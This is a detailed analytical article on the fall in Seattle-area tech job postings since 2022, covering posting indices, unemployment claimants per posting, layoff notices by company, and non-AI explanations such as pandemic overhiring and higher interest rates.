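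Comparing only two dates can hide a deeper fall and a partial recovery between them, as a count of tech openings from the job tracker TrueUp shows. In a 2026 blog post, the investor Tunguz cites TrueUp's figure of 264,000 open tech jobs, 45% below the 2022 peak, a drop close to Seattle's 44%. The post's chart also shows that openings have risen 62% from their low. These figures imply that openings fell from about 480,000 to about 163,000, or by two thirds, and then regained roughly a third of the loss.

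### Past the peak, before the steepest fall

Sources differ on when the national boom peaked, but all put it before September 2022. LinkUp's *August 2022 Jobs Recap* (2022) shows US job listings already below their March high. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, calls May 2022 the peak of the labour market. The technology trade association CompTIA found that tech postings fell for five months before rising in October, according to Field Technologies Online's *Employer Tech Job Postings Increase For The Month, CompTIA Analysis Finds* (2022). That would put the tech peak around April.

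Employment in Seattle still looked strong in September 2022. *Warning signs* (Roberts, 2022) reported that October that the area's information industry had 20% more jobs in September than three years earlier. But Amazon and Microsoft had already signalled slower hiring, and employers across Washington had added only 1,500 jobs in September, after nearly 22,000 in August. Jacob Vigdor, an economist at the University of Washington, described the labour market as "at the top of the roller coaster, about to plummet."

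According to the Washington Employment Security Department, King County had 87,579 job postings across all occupations in September 2022, only 2% fewer than in January. By November it had 74,881, a drop of 14.5% in two months.

Computer postings across the state fell 13.5% between September and October 2022. The time of year can't easily explain the drop, because postings rose 9.6% between the same months in 2021. If King County followed the state, its postings fell as much in the first month of the four-year comparison as they did in an average year.

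CBRE's *Puget Sound Job Postings (May 2023)* (2023) reports that job postings declined steadily in the second half of 2022, then rebounded strongly in the first quarter of 2023 to levels last seen in summer 2022. The data cover all occupations in King, Pierce and Snohomish counties, so other industries may have driven the rebound. Information-sector employment in Seattle and Bellevue kept falling through most of 2023, which makes a lasting recovery in tech postings unlikely.

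### The fall from other starting months

Bulletins from the Washington Employment Security Department (ESD) for 2021 and 2022 give computer postings only for the whole state, and King County's postings only for all occupations together. Neither is the series that Clarridge used, but each can give a rough idea of how computer postings in the county moved. The monthly employer demand reports listed in ESD's online library don't supply the missing county figures, because they start in January 2023, four months after the figure's starting point, and rank the top 20 occupations in each county instead of counting all computer postings.

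The calculation sets September 2022 at 100 in each series and keeps September 2026 at 56, which is where the 44% fall puts it:

fall = 1 − 56 ÷ level in the starting month

Washington state had about 21,960 computer postings in October 2021, 17% more than in September 2022. If Seattle-area tech postings were also 17% higher then, the starting level would be 117 instead of 100, and the fall would be 52% instead of 44%.

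The 2021 totals need one correction, because the supplier got better at detecting expired advertisements in early 2022, which lowered total postings but not new ones. In January 2022 total postings across the state fell 17.9% and new postings 7.1%, according to the Washington Employment Security Department. The estimates in the middle column use 2021 totals reduced by about 12%, on the assumption that better detection caused the whole difference between the two falls.

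| Starting month | Based on computer postings statewide | The same, corrected for expired advertisements | Based on new postings for all occupations in King County |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | 47% | 40% | 50% |
| October 2021 | 52% | 46% | 53% |
| November 2021 | 49% | 42% | 49% |
| September 2022 (the published figure) | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| October 2022 | 35% | 35% | 36% |

These estimates are rough, and the October and November rows also include some seasonal change because they compare those months with September. Still, every starting month in the table gives a fall of at least a third. Most of the 2021 months give a fall about as large as the one from September 2022, or larger, so September 2022 was not an extreme choice. Starting in spring 2022 would probably give a larger fall, because national tech postings peaked then.

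Indeed's index of software development postings in Seattle was 32 on 27 November 2025, according to GeekWire. The index is set to 100 on 1 February 2020, just before the pandemic, so software postings on the site had fallen 68% from their level before the boom. This gives little support to the common objection that figures like the 44% start in an abnormal boom and so show only a return to normal.

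### Seattle compared with the country

The national version of the index followed the same boom and decline, though it stayed much higher. Axios' *Seattle sees higher unemployment, fewer tech jobs* (2024) gives two of the older values, more than 200 in February 2022 and 69 in July 2024. The article describes them as numbers of postings, but they are evidently index levels, since 69 is far too few developer postings for the whole country. Later values come from Indeed Hiring Lab and from *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*, a page in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' FRED database.

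| Starting date | National software index | Change to June 2026, when it was about 72.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2020 | 100 | −27.5% |
| February 2022 | More than 200 | −64% or more |
| July 2024 | 69 | +5% |
| 7 February 2025 | 66.0 | +10% |
| 27 February 2026 | 71.0 | +2% |

Indeed adjusts the index for seasonal patterns, so values from different months can be compared. It also revises old values, and FRED warns that the revised values may differ significantly from those first published. The 2022 and 2024 values are therefore less certain than the later ones.

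In June 2026, the national index was nearly two thirds below its February 2022 level but a tenth above its July 2024 level. September 2022 falls between those two dates, and the index's value for that month isn't known. If the index fell steadily from February 2022 to July 2024, it was near 168 that September, and the drop to June 2026 was about 57%. For the national fall to match Seattle's 44%, the index would need to have dropped to about 130 by September 2022. More than half of a 29-month decline would then have come in the first seven months, which is possible but seems unlikely.

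By these numbers, postings fell further nationally than in Seattle, but the two figures come from different sources. The national figure covers software development postings on one job site. Seattle's 44% comes from thousands of sites and includes postings for support technicians, data scientists and other occupations, which may have fallen less.

Comparing Indeed's national and local figures gives the opposite result. When Seattle's software index was 32, national tech postings were down by almost a third from early 2020, according to GeekWire. Seattle's decline since before the pandemic was therefore about twice the national decline.

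Seattle probably also did worse than the country as a whole after September 2022. Assuming the local index rose as fast as the national one after November 2025, Seattle would have matched the estimated national fall of 57% only if its index had been about 80 in September 2022. Software postings would then have been a fifth below their pre-pandemic level, which seems unlikely when the local information industry had 20% more jobs than in 2019. The index was probably higher, so Seattle's fall was probably larger than 57%.

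By the same reasoning, software postings on Indeed in Seattle fell by much more than 44%. ESD's count covers a wider range of occupations, which probably explains part of the gap. Indeed is also a single site, so if Amazon or Microsoft advertised less there, the local index would drop sharply even if the company still advertised on its own careers page, where Lightcast would find the postings. A large employer's decision has much less effect on a national index. Indeed's data therefore support ESD's finding that postings fell, but can't confirm by how much.

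Indeed postings in Seattle were weak across most job categories, not only software. In late October 2025, the area's postings for all jobs were 35% below their February 2020 level, according to Axios' *Seattle area has nation's second-biggest drop in job listings* (2025). Only the San Francisco area had a larger drop, at 37%. Nationally, Indeed Hiring Lab found that postings for all jobs in June 2026 were about level with February 2020. GeekWire reported that only seven of 45 job categories in Seattle, all in healthcare, were above their pre-pandemic level in late 2025, down from 22 two years earlier.

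### The recovery since 2025

US software postings began to rise again in 2025. Indeed Hiring Lab puts the increase at almost 15% between late February 2025 and June 2026, while postings for all jobs fell 7%. Senior roles account for most of the increase in software postings.

The 15% increase also depends on its starting date. Indeed Hiring Lab counts from 24 February 2025, the day Anthropic launched its coding tool Claude Code. Earlier that month the index was falling by more than a tenth of a point a day, and by the 24th it must have been near 63. Counting from 7 February, when it was 66.0, gives an increase of 10%. The rise was slowing by 2026. FRED lists 71.0 for 27 February 2026, so the index gained only about 1.5 points over the next three to four months.

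Seattle had hardly shared in the recovery by late 2025. Its software index was 31 in late 2023 and 32 in November 2025, according to GeekWire. The index for data and analytics jobs fell from 38 to 29 over the same two years. The main fall in software postings on Indeed had therefore happened by the end of 2023, and postings stayed at that low level for the next two years.

The evidence for 2026 is mixed. *Workforce Index—May 2026* (Seattle-King County Workforce Development Council, 2026), which uses Lightcast's data, gives 69,562 openings for all jobs in King County between March and April, 5% more than in the previous period. But Microsoft's postings fell 46.5% and Google's fell 23.7%.

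The job titles in Seattle-King County WDC's *Key insights from public labor market data* (2026) moved in different directions:

| Job title or employer | Change from the previous period |
|---|---|
| Data engineer | +50.9% |
| Software development engineer | +9.8% |
| Software engineer | −22.1% |
| Registered nurse | −41.0% |
| Providence (hospitals) | +60.7% |
| Swedish Health Services (hospitals) | +32.5% |

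The two software titles describe much the same work. Amazon calls its developers software development engineers, while Microsoft and Google usually call theirs software engineers, so the difference may mostly reflect which company was hiring that spring. Because the WDC gives no counts for the titles, the percentages can't be combined. Total postings for the two titles could have held steady only if those for software development engineers had outnumbered those for software engineers by more than two to one.

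Changes over such short periods are also unreliable. Postings for registered nurses fell by 41% while two large hospital employers advertised far more jobs. The hospitals may have been hiring for other roles, but employers may also have changed how they word or repost their advertisements. The software figures could have changed for the same reasons, so they are weak evidence of a trend.

*Is Software, IT & Cybersecurity a Good Job Market in Seattle-Tacoma-Bellevue, WA?* (2026), a market guide from the job-search company Callings.ai, reports a more encouraging figure. Active postings in those fields rose 15.4% over the year to October 2026. Callings.ai credits the figure to Revelio Public Labor Statistics, a data series from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. It covers all of Washington because the series has no such detail for metropolitan areas. Callings.ai's own database is too small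 to confirm the rise. Amazon, its most active local employer, had just over 75 postings in 90 days.

The count of active postings can also rise because advertisements stay up longer, even if employers place no more of them. Employment in the same fields fell 1.7% over the year in Revelio's series, so the extra postings had not produced a larger workforce.

### Whether postings were still falling

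Fu's article and Clarridge's offer another test, because both use ESD's counts for King County. Fu reported in 2025 that computer postings had fallen by half since the summer of 2022, and Clarridge put them 44% below September 2022 a year later. How postings changed between the two articles depends on how far they had already fallen by September 2022:

| September 2022 compared with summer 2022 | Fu's 2025 level, with September 2022 at 100 | Change from then to September 2026 |
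|---|---|---|
| The same | 50 | +12% |
| 5% lower | 53 | +6% |
| 11% lower | 56 | No change |
| 20% lower | 63 | −10% |

"By half" is a rounded figure, and the two articles may use different times of year, so small differences between their figures mean little. But postings would have had to fall by more than 11% between the summer and September of 2022 for the later figure to show a further decline.

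Revelio's figure is consistent with the top rows. If computer postings in King County rose 15.4% in the year to September 2026, then in September 2025 they were 51% below their September 2022 level. That is very close to the drop of half that Fu reported.

Vance-Sherman's comment to OPB in April 2026 that job postings as a whole were "kind of quieting" points the other way, but it covered every occupation in Washington. The national software index was rising at the time, while postings for all jobs were not.

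Tech postings in the Seattle area were therefore probably no longer falling when Axios published its article in November 2026. Most of the loss had happened by the end of 2023, and postings have most likely risen modestly from a very low level since late 2025. ESD's September 2025 count for the same occupations would show whether they have, but Clarridge gives no figures for the years between 2022 and 2026. "Plunge" describes the four years as a whole but is misleading for 2026. Even so, postings would have to rise 79% from their September 2026 level to return to their September 2022 level.

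## How much competition for jobs has grown

The number of unemployment claimants in tech occupations rose much faster than postings fell. Dividing claimants by postings gives a rough measure of competition:

claimants per posting = claimants in an occupation ÷ postings for that occupation

In King County's computer and mathematical occupations, claimants rose from 900 in September 2022 to 3,747 in September 2026, a factor of 4.2. Postings fell to 56% of their earlier level, so claimants per posting rose by a factor of about 7.4 (4.16 ÷ 0.56). Most of the increase came from the growth in claimants, which alone would have raised the ratio by a factor of 4.2, compared with 1.8 for the fall in postings alone.

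### About one claimant for each new posting

A ratio can still be low after a sevenfold rise. Clarridge doesn't give the number of postings for either month, so the level of the ratio has to be calculated from the earlier estimates of computer postings in King County. The table assumes that new and total postings both fell 44%.

| King County, computer and mathematical | September 2022 | September 2026 |
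|---|---|---|
| Claimants (reported) | 900 | 3,747 |
| New postings (estimate) | 3,800 to 7,500 | 2,100 to 4,200 |
| Claimants per new posting | 0.12 to 0.24 | 0.9 to 1.8 |
| Total postings (estimate) | 9,700 to 18,800 | 5,400 to 10,500 |
| Claimants per total posting | 0.05 to 0.09 | 0.36 to 0.69 |

In September 2022, employers placed four to eight new job advertisements per claimant. Four years later, they placed about one. Including older advertisements that were still online, there were 1.4 to 2.8 postings per claimant in 2026.

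A job search can be very hard even when there is about one claimant per new posting, because claimants are only some of the applicants. Suppose new postings fell from 6,250 to 3,500, and employers filled 80% of the jobs with people who already had work, new graduates or applicants from other places. That would leave 1,250 jobs for 900 claimants in 2022, and 700 jobs for 3,747 claimants in 2026. The 80% is invented for illustration.

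Tech workers also seem to have gone from facing less competition than other workers to facing more. The Washington Employment Security Department reported 4.20 postings per claimant across all occupations in the state in October 2022, or about 0.24 claimants per posting, apparently based on total postings. The King County estimate for computer occupations in September 2022 was less than half as many claimants per posting.

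King County had about 0.6 unemployment claimants per new job posting in September 2026, an estimate pieced together from several sources. Employers in the county posted 35,662 jobs of all kinds that month, according to the October edition of the Workforce Development Council of Seattle-King County's *Workforce Index* (2026). The county had 65,564 unemployed residents, according to the Washington Employment Security Department. Vance-Sherman estimates that about one in three unemployed people in the state files a claim. At that rate, the county would have had about 21,900 claimants. The estimate of claimants per posting for computer occupations is 1.5 to 3 times as high.

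### Claims were unusually low in 2022

September 2022 was a fairly ordinary starting month for postings but close to the best available for claimants. In September 2021, computer postings across Washington outnumbered claimants by nearly four to one, according to The Seattle Times' *Latest data on job openings in Washington shows a labor market still* (2021). That is a little over 0.25 claimants per posting, counting both new and older postings. King County had 0.05 to 0.09 a year later, counted the same way.

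The 2021 figure covers the whole state, and the pandemic was still keeping claims high. But if King County was similar, competition in September 2026 was only about 1.4 to 2.8 times what it had been five years earlier. The 7.4 figure is correct for its dates, but much of it reflects how few tech workers were claiming benefits in 2022.

Across all occupations in Washington state, job postings per unemployment claimant fell from 4.20 in October 2022 to 3.29 in November, according to the state Employment Security Department. The ratio rose from 3.57 to 3.80 between the same months of 2021, so the time of year doesn't explain the drop.

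Most of the later rise in competition had happened by 2025. That year, Fu reported that the number of tech claimants in King County had more than quadrupled since the summer of 2022 while postings had halved, so there were at least eight times as many claimants per posting. Fu's figures are too rough to show whether competition has eased a little since, but they make a large further increase unlikely.

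### Who the count leaves out

The state's figure covers people who had contact with the unemployment insurance system during the month. The Washington Employment Security Department sorts them by the occupation they claim under, so an engineering manager who loses a job usually counts under management. Someone who finds work after claiming for two weeks counts the same as someone in the fifth month of a search.

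If one in three unemployed tech workers filed claims, as in the state overall, the 3,747 claimants would represent about 11,200 unemployed people. That is 17% of everyone unemployed in King County, which seems too high for occupations that make up about 9% of jobs in the wider Seattle area, even allowing for tech's larger share in King County. Unemployed tech workers probably file more often than average, because people who are laid off usually qualify for benefits and people who quit usually don't.

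An undercount distorts the 7.4 only if the missing share changed between 2022 and 2026. It probably did, for two reasons that work in opposite directions. People quit more freely in 2022, so more of that year's unemployed were probably ineligible for benefits, and the rise in claimants would then exaggerate the rise in unemployment. Longer job searches have the opposite effect, because people who use up their benefits drop out of the count.

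Workers laid off by Amazon told the Seattle Times that they would stay on the payroll for about three months without having to work, according to The Spokesman-Review. Someone laid off in October 2025 would then have started claiming benefits around the end of January 2026 and run out around the end of July. By September, that person could have been looking for work for 11 months without being among the 3,747.

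Other people never enter the count at all:

- **People who search while employed.** Derek Tellin, a systems administrator in Seattle, kept his job when his employer laid off the other three members of his team. He applied for 180 jobs and had one interview in three months, as Nickelsburg (2026), in *From coder to shuttle driver*, reported for KUOW.
- **People who quit.** Daniel DePaolo, a software engineer for 20 years, left a job that had burned him out. He looked for another tech job for about seven months, then began driving a shuttle bus for Microsoft employees.
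- **New graduates.** They rarely have the work history that benefits require. Fu reported that the number of Americans earning a bachelor's degree in computer and information sciences each year had almost doubled in a decade.
- **Applicants from elsewhere.** Oracle cut 30,000 jobs and Meta 8,000 in the spring of 2026, according to the Tri-Cities Area Journal of Business' *Washington college grads adapt to AI era job market*. Any of those workers could apply for a job in Seattle.

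The King County figure may leave out some job seekers who live just outside the county. The Daily Herald's *Snohomish County unemployment reaches 5.1%* (2026) connects weak job growth in Snohomish County to residents who work in King County's tech sector. If ESD assigns claimants to the area where they live, the King County figure excludes an unemployed developer from Everett who used to commute to Seattle and would apply for jobs there again.

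### Tech workers' share of unemployment claims

People in computer-related occupations made up 2.3% of weekly unemployment claims in January 2022 and have made up 6% to 10% since 2023, according to the ESD report that Clarridge cites. This share is a useful check on the number of tech claimants, because a general rise in unemployment would increase their number but not their share. The January figure may be slightly low, since winter layoffs in seasonal work such as construction raise total claims.

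The Seattle area's roughly 195,000 computer and mathematical jobs made up about 5.3% of all jobs in Washington in 2025, and the statewide share is higher because the rest of the state has some too. Tech workers therefore filed less than half as many claims in early 2022 as would be expected from their share of employment. They now file at least as many as expected, and probably more.

Clarridge doesn't say whether the percentages refer to new claims or to all claims in progress. Vance-Sherman puts new claims at under 5,000 a week in 2022 and about 6,000 since 2023. If the percentages refer to new claims, tech workers' claims rose from about 115 a week to between 360 and 600, roughly three to five times as many. The fourfold rise in King County's claimants is consistent with that. The 6% to 10% range covers nearly four years, so without the latest figure we can't tell whether tech workers'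 share is now rising or falling.

### How long a search takes

The number of people claiming at any time depends on how many lose their jobs and on how long they stay unemployed:

people claiming = new claims per week × average weeks on benefits

Four times as many claimants could mean four times as many job losses, or twice as many job losses and searches that take twice as long. Statewide figures suggest that longer searches are part of the explanation. New claims rose by only about a fifth after 2022, to roughly their pre-pandemic level, but the number of people collecting benefits kept climbing and reached 82,131 at the end of 2025. Vance-Sherman takes this as a sign that the average search may be getting longer. The figures cover every occupation, so they can't show how long tech workers take to find a job.

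The local evidence on tech workers comes mainly from career coaches. One coach, Laura Close, told Fu in 2025 that her clients needed closer to a year to find work, up from five months. By January 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review, she put the standard search at 12 to 18 months, up from four to nine. Her clients probably search for longer than average, because people who find work quickly have little reason to hire a coach. Her figures are therefore better evidence that searches have lengthened than of how long a typical search takes, as long as she still attracts the same kind of client.

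Job seekers describe similar changes. Tellin also lost a job in 2018 and found another in about four months, getting interviews "all the time". Christina Diaz, who lost two tech jobs in layoffs, told KUOW she had applied for about 300 positions. She collected tickets at Lumen Field, Seattle's football stadium, before getting a contract job.

| Job seeker | Search | Result |
|---|---|---|
| James, software engineer | More than 1,000 applications and a dozen interviews in over two years | A tech job at 25% less pay |
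| Christina Diaz | About 300 applications | A contract job |
| Derek Tellin, systems administrator | 180 applications, one interview in three months | Still looking in early 2026 |
| Daniel DePaolo, software engineer | About seven months | Shuttle driver |
| Eli Goldberg, formerly of Indeed | From May 2023 into 2025 | One offer, for contract work without benefits |

Reporters look for people with a story to tell, so they are less likely to interview an engineer who changed jobs in a month. Vance-Sherman told the Seattle Times in January 2026 that laid-off tech workers were statistically still likely to find jobs, though with "a harder job search than they've ever had". But the accounts show that a search can end in worse work, which the count of claimants does not measure. Diaz, Goldberg and Russell Ollie, a data analyst whom Microsoft laid off in 2025, were all offered contract jobs. Megan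 Slabinski of the staffing firm Robert Half told Nickelsburg that more companies are moving full-time positions to contracts.

The number of applications is a poor measure of competition, though job seekers mention it most. According to Fu, a small tech company that advertised for a software developer on LinkedIn got 2,400 applications in three days, nearly two thirds of the number of tech claimants in the county. Timothy Thomas, a Seattle career coach who had the company as a client, said that job seekers increasingly use AI tools that find advertisements and apply automatically. If everyone sends ten times as many applications, each job gets ten times as many on average, even if the number of job seekers and jobs stays the same.

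This also makes the interview rates hard to compare with those of earlier years. James got about one interview for every 80 applications and Tellin one for 180. In any market, someone who applies only for jobs that are a close match will get interviews at a higher rate than someone who applies for everything.

### Layoff notices and the 2025 state law

Large layoffs are the most visible source of new job seekers because employers have to announce many of them in advance. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act generally applies to employers with at least 100 employees and requires 60 days' notice. It covers a layoff at one site if at least 500 people lose their jobs, or at least 50 if they make up at least a third of the site's workforce. It also covers the closing of a site if at least 50 people lose their jobs.

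Washington widened these rules with the Securing Timely Notification and Benefits for Laid-Off Employees Act, which took effect on 27 July 2025. It covers employers with 50 or more employees in the state and layoffs of 50 or more people within 30 days, and it drops the one-third test. Google's cut of 52 Washington jobs in 2026 and Salesforce's cut of 59 are just above the state threshold. The federal rules would probably not have required notice for either, unless the cut removed at least a third of the jobs at an office.

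Comparisons with earlier years may therefore exaggerate the increase in layoffs. The 2026 cuts in the table below total about 7,000 jobs through September, of which about 2,800 were in rounds of fewer than 500. At most 40% of the total could have gone unreported under the old rules. The real share is probably much smaller, because some of these rounds would have met the one-third test and some employers might have filed notices anyway. The largest rounds at Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were big enough to require notice under either law if most of the jobs were at one site.

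Layoff notices list planned job cuts, not all of which leave someone unemployed. Vance-Sherman told Clarridge in September 2026 that some workers find other positions and that some announced cuts haven't happened yet. One Amazon engineer whose job was cut in January 2026 told the Seattle Times that he would apply to transfer to another team, which would keep him employed even though the notice counted his job as lost.

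Layoff notices also leave out many departures. They don't cover cuts below the reporting threshold, and they usually don't cover contractors, whose legal employer is a staffing firm. They generally exclude people who accept buyouts. Microsoft announced its first employee buyouts in 2026, according to the Tri-Cities Area Journal of Business.

### Job cuts by company

The cuts of 2025 came mostly from Microsoft and Amazon. In 2026 they spread to more employers, though Amazon, Meta and Microsoft still account for almost two thirds of the jobs in the table. The 2025 figures come from the Spokesman-Review, and most of the 2026 figures come from Clarridge. OPB reported Meta's smaller round and Oracle's spring round, and Nickelsburg reported Amazon's latest round in *Amazon, Alaska Airlines cut jobs in Washington state*.

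| Company | Washington jobs cut in 2025 | Washington jobs cut in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2,300 in October | Nearly 2,200 in January, 121 in late summer, 95 in November |
| Microsoft | At least 3,200 | 605 in July |
| Meta | About 400 | 168 in spring, 1,395 in a larger round |
| Oracle | | 491 in spring, 359 in September |
| T-Mobile | | 393 in February, 77 in late summer |
| Bungie (video games, owned by Sony) | | 292 |
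| Expeditors (logistics) | | About 230 |
| Expedia | | 162 |
| Qualtrics | | 117 |
| Uber | | 93 |
| Zillow | | 91 |
| TikTok | | 75 |
| Salesforce | | 59 |
| Google | | 52 |

The blank cells mean only that these articles give no figure for 2025, and the list is incomplete for both years. The totals for Microsoft and Meta run from January 2025 to late January 2026. Some people in the table aren't tech workers in the sense used for the 44% figure. T-Mobile's late-summer cuts came as it closed six stores, and the large companies also cut recruiters, marketers and managers, who claim benefits under other occupations.

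T-Mobile's February figure comes from WARN Firehose's *Washington Layoffs* (2026), a commercial copy of state filings that counts some layoffs twice. The site reports that Washington employers filed six notices covering 972 workers in the first week of February. Its list includes T-Mobile's 393 workers twice and a restaurant closure with 93 workers twice, and those four entries add up to 972. The correct total for the two employers is 486.

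### Why the layoff totals differ

Published totals for the region range from about 4,500 to nearly 30,000 workers, mainly because they cover different areas, periods and industries.

| Count | Area | Period | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, tech sector only | Washington | Year to 30 September 2026 | Up to 10,506, in 34 notices |
| Workforce council, August update | King and other counties | 2026, to 18 August | 9,027, including 6,766 in information |
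| Workforce council, October update | King County | January to October 2026 | 6,912, including 4,477 in information |
| ESD, all industries | Washington | Late September 2024 to 14 October 2025 | Up to 29,175, in 112 notices |

The 10,506 fits the company figures fairly well. The table of job cuts gives about 7,000 for January to September 2026, and Amazon's 2,300 from October 2025 also falls within ESD's 12 months. That total of 9,300 leaves about 1,200 for companies the table doesn't list. Nickelsburg's figure of about 9,000 tech job losses in the Seattle area in the year to March 2026 is close to this, but it covers a different 12 months, including most of Microsoft's cuts in 2025.

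The workforce council's two counts are harder to reconcile. Its information-sector total fell from 6,766 in August to 4,477 in October, although companies announced more cuts in between. The August count included other counties, but few large tech employers have most of their staff outside King County.

The drop may have occurred because the October count leaves out notices that cover workplaces in several counties. Amazon's January round of nearly 2,200 job cuts is about the right size to explain it. Without that round, T-Mobile's statewide cuts, and the cuts at the logistics company Expeditors, the job cuts in the table total about 4,100, close to the council's 4,477.

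The Workforce Development Council of Seattle-King County says that information-sector layoffs in 2026 had already passed the total for all of 2025. But Microsoft and Amazon alone cut about 5,500 Washington jobs in 2025, more than the council's October figure of 4,477. Leaving out Amazon's 2,300 cuts, or counting them in another industry, would also explain this discrepancy. Until the council explains the difference, its October figure is probably too low as a measure of tech layoffs in the county, and its comparison between years is of little use for judging Amazon's layoffs.

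The Washington State Employment Security Department's earlier count of 29,175 included notices from every industry, so comparing it with the 10,506 would wrongly suggest that layoffs had fallen by almost two thirds. The council found that, across all industries in King County, notices in 2026 covered fewer workers than at the same point in 2023 or 2025, but more than in 2024.

### How much of the rise in claimants came from these layoffs

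Layoff notices cover only a small part of all job losses. If employers kept up the pace that the federal turnover survey estimated for December 2024 and December 2025, they would lay off or discharge 360,000 to 420,000 people a year in Washington. The 29,175 workers in notices would be 7% or 8% of that total. The survey's count is so much larger partly because it includes firings and the end of seasonal jobs.

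The share is higher in tech, where a few large companies employ many people. If tech workers filed 360 to 600 new claims a week, they filed between 19,000 and 31,000 in a year. The 34 tech notices covered at most 10,506 workers, some of them in other occupations. Even if all of them had filed claims under a computer occupation, the notices would account for between a third and slightly over half of the new claims. The rest came from smaller cuts, contracts that ended and tech jobs in other industries. This estimate assumes that the 6% to 10% figure refers to new claims.

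New job losses don't appear to be accelerating. Initial unemployment claims in King County through early October 2026 were about 6% below the same point in 2025, according to the workforce council, and the unemployment rate fell from 5.7% in January to 4.8% in September. Those figures cover all occupations, and tech may have done worse. They are consistent with the "low hire, low fire" market that NPR's *Unemployment is low, but frustrations are high for job seekers* describes nationally, in which people with jobs mostly keep them and people without jobs find few openings.

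Much of the hiring is in work that laid-off developers can't easily move into. Private employers in Washington added 16,700 jobs overall in the year to January 2026, according to Axios (2026). Health care added 14,900, while professional services lost jobs. Andy Challenger, of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, told Nickelsburg that laid-off tech workers are increasingly applying in health care and finance. Those who find jobs there stop competing for tech postings, but most laid-off tech workers would need years of retraining to become nurses.

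## Explanations that do not depend on AI

Tech postings in King County could have fallen for at least five reasons unrelated to AI: the end of the pandemic hiring boom, higher interest rates, a change in US tax law, the movement of work to other places, and Seattle's business taxes. A good explanation has to account for why most of the fall probably came before the end of 2023, and why Seattle's software postings ended up much further below their pre-pandemic level than the country's did.

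### The pandemic hiring boom

When people moved their shopping and work online in 2020, tech companies expected the extra demand to last, and they hired for forecast growth as well as existing work. When demand levelled off, they had enough staff or too many, so they stopped creating positions, which alone would have reduced postings.

Amazon fits this account well. Annual revenue in its consumer business rose from $245 billion in 2019 to $434 billion in 2022, according to Amazon, and its worldwide workforce doubled in two years, according to Macrotrends' *Amazon*. Many of the new workers were in warehouses, so Amazon's office headcount in Seattle and Bellevue is a better guide to its demand for developers.

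| Employees | Before or early in the boom | Peak | After the first layoffs | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, worldwide | 798,000 (2019) | 1,608,000 (2021) | 1,525,000 (2023) | 1,556,000 (2024) |
| Amazon, Seattle and Bellevue offices | 63,100 (2020) | 70,100 (about 2022) | 62,000 (2024) | 64,000 (2026) |
| Microsoft, worldwide | 150,000 (about the start of 2020) | 232,000 (December 2022) | 221,000 (June 2023) | 223,000 (June 2026) |

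The timing also fits, because the 44% comparison starts about two months before Amazon, one of the county's largest employers, paused "new incremental hires" in its corporate workforce. "Incremental" suggests that Amazon stopped adding positions but still replaced some people who left. In November 2022 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff in *A note from CEO Andy Jassy about role eliminations* that the pause had begun two weeks earlier. He gave rapid hiring over several years as one reason for the job cuts that followed. By January the planned cuts had reached just over 18,000 roles, as he wrote in *Update from CEO Andy Jassy on role eliminations*.

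Microsoft reduced its staff much less. Its workforce fell by 11,000 in the first half of 2023, according to GeekWire's *New numbers show how Microsoft’s job cuts have impacted its global workforce*. But it had already grown by about 82,000 since GeekWire first reported it above 150,000, partly because Microsoft bought other companies. Microsoft had about 73,000 people in product research and development in June 2022 and 77,000 in June 2026, so it kept most of its pandemic recruits.

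Microsoft's postings could still have fallen steeply, because the company nearly stopped growing and so had fewer new jobs to advertise. It added about 27,000 people a year during the boom and only about 500 a year between June 2022 and June 2026. Local figures are too inconsistent to show whether the same change happened near Seattle. Axios' *Microsoft cuts nearly 900 Seattle-area workers* (2023) cites one count of about 50,000 local employees and another of 61,000 statewide. GeekWire's *Microsoft will cut nearly 2,000 jobs in Washington state* reports about 54,000 employees in the Seattle region in April 2025.

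Indeed's national index of software job postings gives a rough idea of how much of the fall a return to normal could explain. The index was probably between 130 and 168 in September 2022, so a return to its February 2020 level of 100 would have meant a fall of 23% to 40%. If King County's tech postings had followed the same course, the end of the boom would account for between half and nine-tenths of the 44% fall.

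Overhiring during the pandemic explains the fall less well after 2023. An overstaffed company can post fewer jobs than usual for a time by not replacing people who leave. But if 10% of the staff leave each year, a company that is 10% overstaffed reaches the right size in about a year, even without layoffs. Amazon's offices in Seattle and Bellevue had slightly fewer people in 2024 than in 2020. At least by that measure, its pandemic surplus was gone, and it should have gone back to replacing most of the people who left.

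Software postings in Seattle stayed about two thirds below their pre-pandemic level through late 2025. Amazon may have decided that even its 2020 workforce was too large, but pandemic hiring can't explain cutting jobs that existed before most of that hiring took place. That decision would need another explanation, such as slower business growth or a change in how the company works.

### Higher interest rates

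Many tech companies spend money on developers now in the hope of profits years later. Investors value a future profit by asking how much they would need to invest today to end up with the same amount:

value today = future profit ÷ (1 + yearly return required)^years

When safe government bonds pay more, investors demand a higher return from riskier companies too. The table shows how the value of $100 million of profit changes if the required return rises from 6% to 10%.

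| Profit arrives in | Value today at 6% | Value today at 10% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $94.3 million | $90.9 million | −4% |
| 10 years | $55.8 million | $38.6 million | −31% |
| 20 years | $31.2 million | $14.9 million | −52% |

The difference barely affects the value of a company that earns its money this year, but a startup that expects profits in ten years loses nearly a third of its value. Startups then raise less venture capital when they sell investors a share of ownership, so they can hire fewer developers. Suppose investors expect to sell a startup for $200 million in seven years. If they require a return of 15% a year, it is worth about $75 million today. At 20%, it is worth about $56 million, so selling the same share of the company raises a quarter less money.

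The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began raising its main interest rate in March 2022, just before or around the national peak in tech postings.

| Date | Federal Reserve's main rate | Software postings |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Near zero | National index above 200 |
| September 2022 | 3% to 3.25% | The 44% comparison begins |
| July 2023 | 5.25% to 5.5%, the highest level | Still falling nationally |
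| Late 2023 | Unchanged | Seattle index at 31 |
| July 2024 | Unchanged | National index at 69 |
| November 2025 | 3.75% to 4% | Seattle index at 32 |

*Software engineering job openings hit five-year low*, an early 2025 issue of the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, attributes most of the national drop in postings to interest rates, because postings fell as rates rose. Similar falls in Britain, France and Germany fit this explanation, since central banks there also raised rates.

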